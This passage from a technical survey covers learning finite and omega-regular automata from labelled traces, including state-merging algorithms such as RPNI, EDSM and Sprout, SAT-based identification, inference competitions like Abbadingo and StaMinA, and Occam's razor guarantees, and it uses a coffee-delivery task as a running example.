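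Habermehl and Loulergue extend the method to symbolic automata, whose transitions carry conditions such as "a number from 0 to 99" instead of single events. If 0 succeeds and 100 fails, the sample does not determine where the boundary between them lies. Their algorithm, SAI, starts with transitions that allow every number and splits a transition's range only when the sample requires it. For an automaton with |Q| states and |Δ| transitions, SAI's characteristic samples need at most |Δ|(|Q| − 1) + |Q|² words, while an earlier algorithm by Fisman and colleagues needs up to |Δ|(|Q| − 1)|Q|² + |Q|². In one example with five labelled words, changing a single 100 to 99 makes the earlier algorithm fall back on the prefix tree, while SAI still generalises. If the conditions are logical formulas over propositions instead of ranges, efficient identification is impossible unless P = NP.

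Adding clocks to the automata makes even one step of the algorithm hard. In *Learning Event-recording Automata Passively*, Majumdar, Mukherjee and Raskin (2025) study automata whose clocks measure the time since each event last occurred. They prove that deciding whether two states can merge without contradicting the sample is NP-complete, so they use a constraint solver for this test. Every language in their class still has a finite characteristic sample.

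For experiments with ordinary automata, von Berg and Aichernig added a general state-merging program to AALpy, an open-source Python library. The user supplies a compatibility test and a score, and the program handles the colouring, folding and ordering. RPNI needs no score, and EDSM takes a few lines of code. The program can also report each merge as it happens, which helps users find out why an algorithm failed on a particular sample.

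### The learner cannot check its own sample

The procedure for building a characteristic sample starts from the target's access words and distinguishing endings, which are what the learner is trying to find. Habermehl and Loulergue acknowledge that, in practice, a sample is not guaranteed to contain a characteristic one. RPNI returns an automaton consistent with whatever sample it is given, so a consistent result is not evidence that the sample contains a characteristic one.

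The ten coffee traces also fit the 2-limit task, in which the agent fails for good once it has entered the office twice before its first coffee. If that were the true task, every label would be the same, so RPNI would perform the same merges and wrongly return the coffee machine. The traces are therefore characteristic for the coffee task but not for the 2-limit task. A characteristic sample for the 2-limit task must include a trace that the two tasks label differently, such as ooco, but a learner cannot determine from the ten traces alone that it needs one.

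## What changes when the task never ends?

The coffee task ends with the first delivery. Other tasks go on for ever: a robot may have to deliver coffee again and again, or a guard may have to keep returning to every post. A task of this kind gives a verdict on infinite sequences of events, called infinite words. It is omega-regular if a finite automaton can recognise the successful ones. An infinite run has no last state, so the verdict depends on which transitions the automaton uses infinitely often. Three acceptance conditions are common:

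- A Büchi automaton has some marked transitions and accepts a word if its run uses marked transitions infinitely often.
- A co-Büchi automaton accepts if its run uses marked transitions only finitely often.
- A parity automaton has a number, called a priority, on each transition. It accepts if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

Suppose that the agent must enter the office infinitely often if people ask for coffee infinitely often. A parity automaton with one state can express this by giving office visits priority 0, requests priority 1 and all other events priority 2. (Some papers put the marks and priorities on states instead, which can require more states but expresses the same tasks.)

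The recurring coffee task requires infinitely many deliveries. If the agent never stops entering the two squares, it succeeds exactly when both c and o occur infinitely often. If the agent received a reward at each delivery, those rewards would label every finite trace, and the methods for reward machines would apply. Here, however, the only label is the verdict on the whole infinite word.

### No finite trace settles the verdict

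After any finite trace, the agent can still succeed by alternating between the two squares for ever, or fail by entering only the office, so no finite trace confirms or refutes the recurring coffee task. Some other endless tasks are easier, such as "never enter the kitchen", which a single visit refutes. De la Higuera and Janodet showed in 2004 that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such safety tasks from finite traces, as Bohn and Löding (2024) report in *Constructing Deterministic Parity Automata from Positive and Negative Examples*. Their traces are labelled by whether all, or at least one, of their infinite continuations succeed or fail. Such labels are useless for the recurring coffee task, because every finite trace has some continuations that succeed and some that fail.

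The learner needs infinite examples that have finite descriptions. An ultimately periodic word u(v)^ω is a finite beginning u followed by a finite block v that repeats forever. For example, c(o)^ω is one coffee visit followed by office visits forever.

Words of the form u(v)^ω are enough to tell any two different omega-regular tasks apart. Suppose two deterministic parity automata disagree about some infinite word. When both run on that word, they eventually use only transitions that they use infinitely often. After that point, some stretch v of the word uses all of those transitions and returns both automata to the states in which it began. If u is everything before v, then on u(v)^ω each automaton uses the same transitions infinitely often as on the original word, so the two disagree about u(v)^ω as well.

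An agent cannot observe an infinite word. After a thousand deliveries it has a long finite trace and can only assume that the pattern will continue, so the examples must come from another source. A person who specifies the task can write them down, for example (co)^ω for "fetch, deliver, repeat". A simulator can also generate them if the environment is finite and deterministic and the agent's policy has finite memory, because the run loops once the combined state of agent and environment repeats. Someone still has to label each generated word as satisfying the task or not.

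If an automaton for the task already exists, a verification tool can supply both an example word and the verdict on it. Bohn and Löding describe a method by Barth and Hofmann that does this to shrink a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. The method collects periodic words from the given automaton and uses a Boolean satisfiability solver to search for a smaller automaton that fits them. It then tests whether the two automata are equivalent and, if not, adds a new example from the test.

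### Histories with the same future can need different states

The Myhill-Nerode equivalence carries over to infinite words, where it is called the right congruence of the task. Two finite histories are equivalent if every infinite continuation is accepted after both or after neither. In the recurring coffee task, all histories are equivalent because no finite beginning affects whether c and o occur infinitely often.

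A deterministic Büchi automaton still needs more than one state. With only one, it would have two loops, one for c and one for o. The c loop cannot have a mark because c^ω is a failure, and the o loop cannot have one because o^ω is also a failure. But with no marks, the automaton would reject (co)^ω, which is a success.

Two states are enough, one in which the agent needs coffee and one in which it has coffee. Event c leads from the first to the second, and o leads back on a marked transition. The other two events leave the state unchanged. Both states accept the same infinite continuations, which cannot happen in a minimal DFA, but the automaton still needs both to recognise each delivery.

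A richer acceptance condition, requiring both loops to be used infinitely often, could make the one-state automaton work here, but a richer condition doesn't always help. *Polynomial Identification of ω-Automata* (Angluin, Fisman and Shoval, 2022) gives an example corresponding to the task "from some point on, repeat cco for ever". All histories are again equivalent. With one state, (cco)^ω and (co)^ω use the same two loops infinitely often, so no condition on those loops can accept the first and reject the second.

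A continuation that separates two histories still proves that they need different states, but a learner can no longer justify merging them by the absence of such a continuation, because they may need different states anyway.

### When states still match classes of histories

Angluin and colleagues asked which automata for infinite words a learner can identify in polynomial time from polynomial-size samples, as RPNI does for DFAs. They proved that no learner can do this for nondeterministic automata, whether the acceptance condition is Büchi, co-Büchi, parity or one of several others. The proof adapts de la Higuera's cycles of prime length, using them to count the events before the part of the word that repeats forever.

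Their positive result covers deterministic automata with exactly one state per class of histories. The original coffee task is one of these if it is redefined to give verdicts on infinite words. The continuation o^ω separates "no coffee yet" from "has coffee", and c^ω separates "has coffee" from "done". A learner can therefore recover the states and transitions much as it would for a DFA, then look for an acceptance condition that fits the sample. If the result contradicts the sample, the algorithm falls back on a prefix tree. Each branch is just long enough to separate one example from the others, and every word that begins with that branch gets the example's verdict.

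Angluin and colleagues cite a small experiment in which the vast majority of randomly generated automata were in the group. If a task's verdict never depends on a finite beginning, however, all histories are equivalent, so an automaton in the group can have only one state. When the acceptance condition is on states, as in their paper, a one-state automaton accepts either every word or none. The group therefore excludes the recurring coffee task and every other non-trivial task of this kind.

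### Growing an automaton instead of merging a tree

RPNI starts from a prefix tree, but a tree that stores infinite words would itself be infinite. Cutting off the branches and closing them into loops would fix the lengths of the loops before the algorithm had learned anything. Bohn and Löding (2021), in *Constructing deterministic ω-automata from examples by an extension of the RPNI algorithm*, avoid the tree with an algorithm called Sprout, which adds one transition at a time:

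1. Start with one state and no transitions.
2. Follow the successful examples through the automaton and find the missing transition that one of them reaches first.
3. Try the existing states as its target, in a fixed order, and keep the first one that does not conflict with the sample.
4. If every existing state causes a conflict, create a new state as the target.
5. Stop when every successful example has an infinite run, and choose the marks or priorities.

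To detect conflicts in a Büchi automaton, Sprout compares the transitions that the examples use infinitely often. The transitions can be marked to fit the sample exactly when every success uses infinitely often at least one transition that no failure uses infinitely often. For parity automata, suitable priorities exist unless the transitions used infinitely often by some group of successes, taken together, are exactly those used infinitely often by some group of failures. Sprout also reports a conflict if a success and a failure leave the unfinished automaton from the same state with the same events still to come. These checks all take polynomial time.

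### One sample, several recurring tasks

Suppose the sample contains the success (co)^ω and the failures c^ω and o^ω. At least two recurring tasks fit it. One is the recurring coffee task. Another, strict alternation, requires that from some point on the agent never enter the same square twice in a row.

| Word | Recurring coffee | Strict alternation |
|---|---|---|
| (co)^ω | succeeds | succeeds |
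| c^ω | fails | fails |
| o^ω | fails | fails |
| (coo)^ω | succeeds | fails |

The first three rows are the sample, and the fourth distinguishes the two tasks. An agent that makes one unnecessary office visit after every delivery does well under the first task and fails under the second.

When Sprout is used to learn a Büchi automaton, it returns neither of them. It starts with state 0 and adds a transition on c from 0 back to 0, since nothing in the sample prevents this. If o also led back to 0, the success (co)^ω would use only the two loops that the failures use, so Sprout creates state 1 as the target for o. It then adds a transition on c from 1 to 0. The only success in the sample now has an infinite run, so Sprout stops, leaving state 1 with no transition on o. The automaton rejects any word that requires a missing transition, so it represents a third task, which is to enter the office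 infinitely often but never twice in a row.

If we add (coo)^ω as a success, Sprout needs a transition for o from state 1. If that transition leads to state 0, there is a conflict, because the new success uses the loop for c and both transitions for o, and each of these is also used infinitely often by one of the failures, either c^ω or o^ω. A transition back to state 1 works. Sprout then marks the two transitions between the states, so the automaton accepts exactly when the agent switches squares infinitely often, which is the recurring coffee task.

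The four examples still do not single out this task. They also fit a version of strict alternation that allows two visits in a row to the same square but not three. More generally, a stricter task could allow at most k visits in a row to the same square from some point on. In any successful periodic example of the recurring coffee task, the repeated block contains both events, so a large enough k allows everything the example repeats. Every finite sample from the recurring coffee task therefore also fits one of these stricter tasks, just as every finite sample from the original task fits some k-limit task.

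Bohn and Löding proved that samples of polynomial size are enough for Sprout to identify every task whose automaton has one state per class of histories. As the recurring coffee task shows, Sprout can also learn some tasks outside this group. But it cannot learn "make four coffee visits in a row infinitely often, or four office visits in a row infinitely often". Given enough examples of this task, Sprout adds a self-loop at each state but then cannot close a larger cycle. On any such cycle, one word can take each self-loop four times before moving on, and another can take each just once. Both words use the same transitions infinitely often, but the first succeeds and the second fails. Sprout therefore keeps adding states to a chain until it reaches a preset limit.

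### A learner that reaches every omega-regular task

Periodic words are enough to learn the omega-regular tasks that Sprout cannot. Gold's enumeration, applied to parity automata, identifies every omega-regular task in the limit but takes exponential time. In the 2024 paper, Bohn and Löding gave what was, to their knowledge, the first polynomial-time learner for deterministic automata that also identifies every omega-regular task in the limit.

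Their algorithm uses a second equivalence alongside the right congruence, based on what happens when a stretch of events repeats for ever. Roughly, two stretches x and y differ if, for some z, repeating xz for ever succeeds and repeating yz for ever fails, or the reverse. In the recurring coffee task, c and o differ because adding o to each gives (co)^ω, which succeeds, and (oo)^ω, which fails. Non-empty stretches fall into three classes: those with only coffee visits, those with only office visits, and those with both.

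The algorithm turns these classes into priorities. A stretch with both events gets priority 0, because repeating it always succeeds, whatever the agent adds to it. All other stretches get priority 1. A parity automaton can output 0 whenever both events have occurred since the last 0, and 1 at every other step. The smallest priority that appears infinitely often is 0 exactly when the agent visits both squares infinitely often.

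For more complicated tasks, each class of histories has its own set of classes of stretches. Combining these sets directly could produce an exponentially large automaton. The algorithm avoids this by computing priorities only along the examples in the sample. It then runs a query-based learner for Mealy machines, answers the learner's queries from those priorities, and obtains a small automaton that fits the sample.

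The best general bound that Bohn and Löding prove on the size of a sufficient sample is exponential in the size of the smallest parity automaton. The bound becomes polynomial if the number of priorities and the largest number of states that share one class of histories are both fixed. Both numbers are 2 for the recurring coffee task. The exponential bound is an upper bound for this algorithm, so it does not imply that every learner needs that many examples.

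Starting with the easier group of tasks would not simplify learning with queries. In the 2021 paper, Bohn and Löding proved that if automata with one state per class could be learned efficiently from membership and equivalence queries, so could all deterministic automata of the same type. A query learner for all these automata would in turn yield a passive learner that needs only polynomial time and data.

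### Tasks that ignore every finite beginning

Fixing the number of states per class is especially restrictive for recurring tasks. If all histories are equivalent, the limit applies to the whole automaton, and only finitely many tasks over a given set of events remain. In *Minimal History-Deterministic Co-Büchi Automata*, Löding and Walukiewicz (2025) overcome this restriction for co-Büchi tasks by learning a different kind of automaton.

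A history-deterministic automaton may have several next states for the same event, but a rule based only on the events so far can select among them without losing any word the automaton should accept. For co-Büchi tasks, these automata can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones. Each co-Büchi task also has a canonical smallest history-deterministic automaton, which can be computed in polynomial time from any history-deterministic automaton for the task. By contrast, minimising deterministic automata is NP-hard for every type that can express all omega-regular tasks.

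Consider a guard with 20 posts who fails if he eventually stops visiting at least one of them. An automaton for these failures needs 20 states, one for each guess about which post he neglects. The automaton stays in its state while he visits other posts. If he enters the guessed post, it takes a marked transition to any state. A suitable rule for choosing that state is to guess the post he has left unvisited longest. If he neglects a post forever, the guesses eventually settle on a neglected post and the marked transitions stop. If he keeps returning to all of them, every guess eventually proves wrong and the marked transitions continue forever.

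Löding and Walukiewicz describe the states of the smallest automaton through an equivalence on pairs of finite words, where the second word is the start of a stretch that will repeat. In the guard's case, each set of posts visited during the stretch gives a different class, so there are 2²⁰ classes, but the automaton uses only the 20 in which exactly one post is missing. A learner therefore cannot list every class and then discard the unneeded ones. Some classes may contain only pairs of exponential length. The useful classes always contain short pairs, and finding them is the most complex part of the algorithm. The resulting learner runs in polynomial time and has characteristic samples of polynomial size, with no limit on the number of states per class.

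The complement of the recurring coffee task is a co-Büchi task, although the task itself is not. If we swap the success and failure labels, the algorithm can learn an automaton that recognises runs in which deliveries eventually stop. Löding and Walukiewicz note that every omega-regular task is a finite Boolean combination of co-Büchi tasks. This does not immediately give a learner for all of them, because each example is labelled only with the verdict on the whole combination, not on its parts.

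## How hard is automaton inference in practice?

Most recorded data lies between the worst-case samples of the hardness proofs and a characteristic sample, where the theory gives little guidance. Since 1997, researchers have used competitions to study inference from such intermediate samples. The organisers generate hidden automata, publish finite traces with their verdicts, and check how well each entrant predicts the verdicts on new traces.

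### Abbadingo One

Kevin Lang and Barak Pearlmutter ran the Abbadingo One competition in 1997. Earlier experiments had mostly used tiny targets. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998) note in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* that the largest machine in one popular test suite had five states. The competition's targets had about 64, 128, 256 or 512 states and two events. To build a target of nominal size n, the organisers drew random transitions between 5n/4 states, kept the states reachable from a random start state, and tossed a coin for each state's verdict. The training traces were random binary strings of up to 2 log₂ n + 3 events (15 events for 64 states), each with a single verdict at its end.

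For each size there were four levels of sample density. The scale started from a counting bound. There are only 2^s possible outcomes for s verdicts, so s verdicts can distinguish at most 2^s automata. By this bound, distinguishing all automata with 64 states requires at least 542 traces. At level IV, the densest, Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm already worked, so the organisers offered those problems only as practice. The other three levels gave twelve challenge problems.

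Entrants labelled 1,800 new traces per problem and submitted the labels to a server, which reported only whether at least 99 per cent were correct. This was too little feedback for anyone to tune a program to the test set. To win, an entrant had to be the first to solve a problem, and no other solved problem could be both at least as large and at least as sparse.

About 25 people took part in the competition. Hugues Juillé solved four of the smaller problems with a computationally intensive parallel search. Rodney Price then devised evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), which solved the problems at levels III and II with up to 512 states. Juillé added a search over EDSM's first few merges and solved the sparsest 64-state problem. They shared the win, Price for solving a 512-state problem from 60,000 traces and Juillé for solving a 64-state problem from 1,521. The sparsest problems with 128,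 256 and 512 states remained unsolved, and the competition's website, *Abbadingo One*, lists nine of the twelve problems as solved.

Lang and colleagues later ran EDSM on 100 new random problems of each kind. The table gives the number of training traces and EDSM's median error on new ones:

| States | Level III | Level II | Level I (sparsest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,478 traces, 0.11% | 2,499 traces, 0.4% | 1,521 traces, 48% |
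| 128 | 10,723 traces, 0.04% | 7,553 traces, 0.14% | 4,382 traces, 48% |
| 256 | 28,413 traces, 0.04% | 19,834 traces, 0.14% | 11,255 traces, 50% |
| 512 | 87,500 traces, 0.01% | 60,000 traces, 0.04% | 32,500 traces, 50% |

The density of the sample mattered much more than the number of states. For 512 states, cutting the sample from 60,000 traces to 32,500 raised the error from almost zero to about 50%. At the same level, targets with eight times as many states were no harder to infer. This is partly because the organisers gave larger targets more traces relative to the counting bound. Level II has 4.6 times as many traces as the bound for 64 states and 10.2 times as many for 512.

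### Why merging fails so suddenly

Price's reasoning explains the sharp drop. EDSM needs at most 65 merges to build a 64-state automaton over two events. Suppose a wrong merge has a 50 per cent chance of producing a conflict each time it compares two labels. If every merge passes ten comparisons, the probability that all 65 are correct is about 93 per cent, but if every merge passes only five, it is about 13 per cent. For the 64-state problems in the competition, the best first merge passed 19 comparisons at level III, 13 at level II and 5 at level I. Each wrong merge also distorts later comparisons, so a few early mistakes are enough to ruin the result.

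The sparsest samples may still contain enough information to determine the target. At 64 states, level I has 2.8 times as many traces as the counting bound, and Juillé's search found an automaton that was at least 99 per cent accurate, although greedy merging could not.

Small design choices also matter near this limit. On 64-state problems with 2,500 traces, the usual version of EDSM, which turns every unmergeable blue state red before it merges anything, had a median error of 0.4 per cent. Reversing that priority raised the median error to 39 per cent. Another test used 1,000 problems with 2,000 traces each. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm reached 99 per cent accuracy on 26 of them, the red-blue version of EDSM on 311, and a slower version that considers all pairs of states on 379. Running both versions of EDSM and keeping the smaller automaton reached that accuracy on 423. Guillaumier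 and Abela later reported a method that finds the exact target automaton, or one with a low error, considerably more often than EDSM.

Random targets suit algorithms like EDSM because their states are randomly labeled accepting or rejecting, which makes them easy to tell apart, as in the "typical" automata of Freund and colleagues. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can defeat EDSM.

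### Noisy labels and other tasks

A single wrong label can block a correct merge. Lucas (2004) announced a contest on learning DFAs from noisy data for that year's Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference. One approach to noise is to stop requiring the automaton to match every training label. *Learning deterministic finite automata with a smart state labeling evolutionary algorithm* describes a program that evolves only the transitions, then marks each state as accepting or rejecting, whichever best fits the training labels. The correct labels at a state can then outweigh a few wrong ones.

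Three later competitions set different tasks, so their scores are not comparable with those for labelled traces. Entrants estimated the probability of each string in PAutomaC (2012), predicted a sequence's next symbol in SPiCe (2016), and extracted simpler models from trained neural networks in TAYSIR (2023).

### StaMinA and larger alphabets

The organisers of StaMinA, a 2010 competition on inferring models of software, considered Abbadingo's targets unrealistic. A program can respond to many events, such as mouse clicks and function calls, and a few of its states, such as a main menu, have far more connections than the rest. In *A Framework for the Competitive Evaluation of Model Inference Techniques*, Walkinshaw, Bogdanov and colleagues examined 20 software models and designed a generator to imitate them. They also found that a model's depth, the number of steps needed to reach its farthest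 state, was roughly 0.36 times its number of states, plus 1.3. This gives a depth of about 24 for 64 states, whereas Abbadingo's 64-state targets all had a depth of 10.

StaMinA had 100 targets of about 50 states each. Their alphabets had 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 events, and entrants received 100, 50, 25 or 12.5 per cent of a full training set. Each of the 20 combinations of alphabet size and training share formed a cell of five targets. With many events, almost every random string is a failure, so an automaton that rejects everything would be right almost every time. The organisers therefore generated traces by random walks through the target and scored entrants by the harmonic mean of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. Rejecting everything earns 0. To solve a cell, an entrant had to score at least 0.99 on all five targets.

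Walkinshaw, Lambeau and colleagues (2012), in *STAMINA*, report that many entries substantially improved on the state of the art. The winner was DFASAT, which combines state merging with a satisfiability solver. Heule and Verwer, in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*, compare its average scores with EDSM's (EDSM first in each pair):

| Events | Full sample | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
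|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.98 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.52 / 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.51 / 0.95 | 0.50 / 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 0.99 | 0.55 / 0.97 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.65 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 0.97 | 0.52 / 0.95 |

All the targets are about the same size, so the fall along each row comes from the smaller samples. DFASAT solved every problem with a full sample in under 15 minutes. It also solved the 50-event cell with half the sample, but no cell with a quarter of the sample or less. One two-event problem with half the sample remained unsolved after 24 hours.

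DFASAT outperforms EDSM when there are many events partly because it assumes that each state in a software model usually allows only a few of the possible events, and that few states allow the same ones. It therefore prefers to merge states that share the same next events. Heule and Verwer add that the samples with larger alphabets contained fewer duplicate traces, which probably helped.

On the sparser samples, DFASAT made its predictions by vote. It generated about 100 small automata that fitted the sample, then accepted a new trace if at least 10 per cent of them accepted it. The automata often disagreed. On one problem with five events, raising the threshold from 30 to 90 per cent lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.45. A vote like this is an improper predictor, so it lacks the small set of machine states that a reinforcement-learning agent needs.

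### Exact search with a satisfiability solver

Heule and Verwer (2010), in *Exact DFA Identification Using SAT Solvers*, treat the search for a smallest DFA as a colouring problem. Each state of the prefix tree gets one of k colours, and tree states of the same colour merge into one DFA state. Two tree states conflict if merging them would join a success with a failure. In the first coffee sample, ε, c and co all conflict with one another, so they need three colours, while o can share a colour with either ε or c. Tree states of the same colour must also have successors of the same colour on each event, which ordinary colouring does not require. The translation into Boolean constraints uses variables for three kinds of statement: "tree state v has colour i", "event a leads from colour i to colour j" and "colour i accepts". A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver then looks for values that meet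 all the constraints. If it proves that none exist, the program adds a colour and tries again, so the first k that works is the size of the smallest consistent DFA.

The number of constraints grows roughly with k² times the number of tree states. In a simpler translation, it grows with the square of the number of tree states and soon becomes too large. Much of the remaining search is redundant, because renaming the states gives the same automaton. With ten states and a fixed start state, there are 362,880 ways to number the others. Heule and Verwer reduce this redundancy by fixing the colours of a group of tree states that all conflict with one another. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, instead number the states in the order a breadth-first or depth-first search reaches them.

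According to Heule and Verwer, specialised searches that predate the SAT translation could often find a smallest DFA of 20 states over two events within a few minutes. *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, the 2009 version of their SAT work, reports that solvers efficiently solved every problem in a well-known suite of random targets. Wieczorek and colleagues (2021) developed an alternative for solvers that also handle more expressive statements than Boolean ones.

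StaMinA's problems were too large for this method alone. Their translations would have had hundreds of millions of constraints, and solvers at the time could handle only a few million. DFASAT therefore merged states greedily until the successful traces reached fewer than 1,000 states, then passed the remaining problem to the solver. With 50 colours, 1,000 tree states give about 2.5 million constraints. The solver found a solution within five minutes if one existed, but took between a minute and an hour to prove that none did, so DFASAT stopped each attempt after five minutes. Its automata are not guaranteed to be the smallest that fit the sample, because an early merge may have excluded the smallest one or the solver may have run out of time on a smaller k.

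### Neural networks and language models

State merging can also do badly on samples that look large enough. Soubki and Heinz (2023) compared it with neural networks on MLRegTest, a benchmark of regular languages. The networks, which had hundreds of thousands of parameters, did better, although RPNI's theory would suggest a stronger result for state merging. Soubki and Heinz draw attention to the length of the shortest training strings. If a sample has only long traces, the prefix tree has few labels near its root, so RPNI's first merges are mostly guesses.

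Language models can attempt the same kind of inference from examples in a prompt. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested them on rules for rewriting strings, such as "replace a with b whenever it comes after b". Unlike DFAs, these rules map strings to strings, but they come from simple classes that also have polynomial-time learners and characteristic samples. The prompt gave the class, the alphabet and the number k of neighbouring symbols that a rule could involve, and the examples always included a characteristic sample.

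One of the harder settings had four symbols, k = 4 and three rules to find. The sample was twice the minimum size, which was 680 examples for one of the three classes. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, produced rules consistent with the whole sample for one function in ten in two of the classes and three in ten in the third. It recovered between 63 and 73 per cent of the individual rules. The other five models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, never produced rules consistent with the whole sample. Unlike these models, RPNI always gives an answer that fits the sample.

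Adding correct examples until the sample was four or five times the minimum size reduced the language models' consistency almost to zero. Repeating the original examples to the same length reduced it much less. Extra correct examples cannot cause this failure in an algorithm that already has its characteristic sample.

These scores date from March 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores do not show how well current models infer such rules. They also measure only what a model can work out in text. Hua and colleagues advise against using the known polynomial-time algorithms on the benchmark because these would make it trivial. Outside a benchmark, a model that can run code could pass the traces to a state-merging program such as the one in AALpy.

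### From random targets to reward machines

Task automata are usually much smaller than the targets in these competitions. For a task with ten states and a prefix tree of 10,000 states, the SAT translation has about a million constraints, within the range that solvers handled for StaMinA. The number of constraints does not determine the running time, but for tasks of this size the sample is more likely to be the obstacle than the search.

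Observing the reward at every step helps, because a trace of 15 events then provides 15 labels instead of one. But when a task gives a reward only at the end, nearly all of the labels are the same. If one label in a hundred is a success and a wrong merge compares labels at random, each comparison has about a 2 per cent chance of revealing the mistake, instead of the 50 per cent in Price's calculation. Ten comparisons would catch the mistake 18 per cent of the time, and it would take about 350 to match the reliability of ten comparisons in Abbadingo. Tasks that give different rewards for different steps are easier in this respect, because their labels vary more.

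Many tasks also require a sequence of steps, which makes their automata deep. Suppose a task has ten steps, only one of five events is correct at each step, and any wrong event sends the agent back to the start. A random trace of ten events completes the task about once in ten million attempts. StaMinA's organisers avoided this problem by walking through the target automaton, which an agent cannot do because it does not yet know the target.

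The competitions also drew their training and test traces in the same way, as PAC learning assumes. A reinforcement-learning agent's traces depend on its policy, so it may record thousands of episodes that all follow nearly the same route. Such a sample is large by Abbadingo's standards but can still lack the one short trace, such as oo or cco in the coffee task, that rules out a wrong machine.

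## Is the smallest consistent automaton likely to be the right one?

Gold's enumeration, JIRP and the exact satisfiability methods all look for an automaton with the fewest states. Small automata are convenient because people can read them and because a reinforcement-learning agent has fewer pairs of environment state and machine state to learn about. There is also a statistical guarantee that an automaton from a small class will predict new traces well if it fits enough random ones. A designer may also believe that real tasks tend to be simple, which would make a small automaton more likely than a large one. Convenience has no bearing on correctness, so the case for the smallest automaton depends on the guarantee and the belief about tasks.

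### A guarantee from counting

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) showed in *Occam's razor* that a polynomial-time method for finding nearly minimum consistent hypotheses is a PAC learner. The proof is short. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite class H of automata, fixed before it sees any data, and receives m independent random traces with correct labels. An automaton is bad if its error exceeds ε.

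1. A bad automaton gives a random trace the right label with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore fits all m traces with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| bad automata, so the probability that at least one of them fits is at most |H| e^(−εm).
3. This probability is at most δ if m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With three states and two events, |H| is at most 5,832, and its natural logarithm is 8.67. For ε = δ = 0.05 the bound is (8.67 + 3.00)/0.05, so with 234 traces there is at least a 95 per cent probability that every three-state machine that fits them has an error of at most 5 per cent. For ten states the number of traces rises only to 1,120, because it depends on the logarithm of the size of the class.

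The guarantee covers every consistent automaton in the class, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. It also doesn't rule out the wrong coffee machines. If one trace in a thousand begins with oo, a sample of 234 traces has about a four in five chance of containing no such trace. The machine that rewards an office visit at any event except the first can then still be consistent with the sample.

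### Any small class will do

The guarantee depends on the number of candidates, not on how many states they have, how simple they are or whether they resemble real tasks. For example, the k-limit tasks cap the office visits before the first coffee at k. Letting k run from 1 to 5,832 gives a class of 5,832 tasks, the largest of which needs 5,835 states. There are at most 5,832 three-state machines, so the calculation gives the same bound for both classes. A learner that fixes the k-limit class in advance and finds a member that fits 234 random traces gets exactly the same guarantee as one that does this with the three-state machines. If no candidate fits, there is no guarantee.

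Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a qualified justification for simplicity, which supports keeping the model (the class of candidates) simple. In a later paper under the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to methods that trade some fit for simplicity. He accepts that the learning guarantees are relative to the chosen model, which threatens to make any argument for simplicity circular. He answers with a means-ends argument, in which simplicity is a means to reliable learning and need not be a sign of truth.

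A learner can also benefit from the guarantee without finding the smallest automaton. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* defines an Occam algorithm as one that returns a consistent hypothesis of at most (n × s)^α × m^β bits, where n is the length of the examples, s is the size of the target, m is the number of examples, and α and β are constants with β below 1. The hypothesis must therefore grow more slowly than the sample. A table of all the examples fails this test because it takes n + 1 bits per example, and it has no predictive power either. The required number of examples grows as the other quantities raised to the power 1/(1 − β), which is 2 for β = 0.5 and 10 for β = 0.9, so the guarantee is weaker when the algorithm compresses the sample less.

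Board and Pitt proved a partial converse, that an efficient PAC learner yields an Occam algorithm in any class where a learner can add a list of exceptions to a hypothesis without leaving the class. DFAs are such a class. Unless NP = RP, no efficient PAC learner can output DFAs, so no efficient algorithm can achieve even the mild compression required of an Occam algorithm in the worst case.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

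A learner that does not know the number of states can still get a guarantee by measuring description length, the number of bits in an automaton's code. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the values 2^(−length) add up to at most 1 and can serve as prior probabilities. The learner divides the permitted failure probability δ among the automata in the same proportions and repeats the calculation for each one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every automaton of L bits that fits all m traces has an error of at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. Keeping this bound at 5 per cent takes about 14 more traces for each additional bit.

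This works for any code the learner fixes beforehand, including one that gives a k-limit task a shorter codeword than it gives the coffee task. Treating 2^(−length) as the actual probability of a task requires the further assumption that real tasks are simple as measured by that code.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, encode a DFA by its number of states, its accepting states and the transitions that change the state. Any transition missing from the list leads back to the state it started from. With three states and two events, a listed transition has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible combinations of source, event and target, so it takes about 4.2 bits. If the transitions out of the accepting state lead back to it, the six coffee candidates compare as follows:

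| Task | States | Listed transitions | Prior relative to the true task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office at any time after coffee (the true task) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Office after an odd number of coffee visits | 3 | 3 | 1/18 |
| Coffee, then either place | 3 | 3 | 1/18 |
| Office at any event except the first | 3 | 3 | 1/18 |
| Office at an even-numbered event | 3 | 4 | 1/324 |
| Any two places | 3 | 4 | 1/324 |

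Six candidates tie on state count, and this code breaks the tie in favour of the true task. A code that lists the target of every transition would restore the tie. Ranking by formula length gives yet another order. In temporal logic, "any two places" is "next true", meaning the trace has a second event. The coffee task needs the longer formula "eventually (c and strictly later o)", so a learner biased towards short formulas would choose the wrong task.

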